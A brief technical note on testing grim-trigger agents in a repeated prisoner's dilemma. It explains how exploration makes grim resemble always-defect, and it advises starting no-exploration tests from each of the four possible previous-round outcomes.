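When agents explore, grim looks almost the same as always defecting, because one random defection ends cooperation until both agents cooperate by chance in the same round. When exploration is turned off, grim agents cooperate in every round if they start after mutual cooperation and in none if they start after a defection. Tests without exploration should therefore start the agents from each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.
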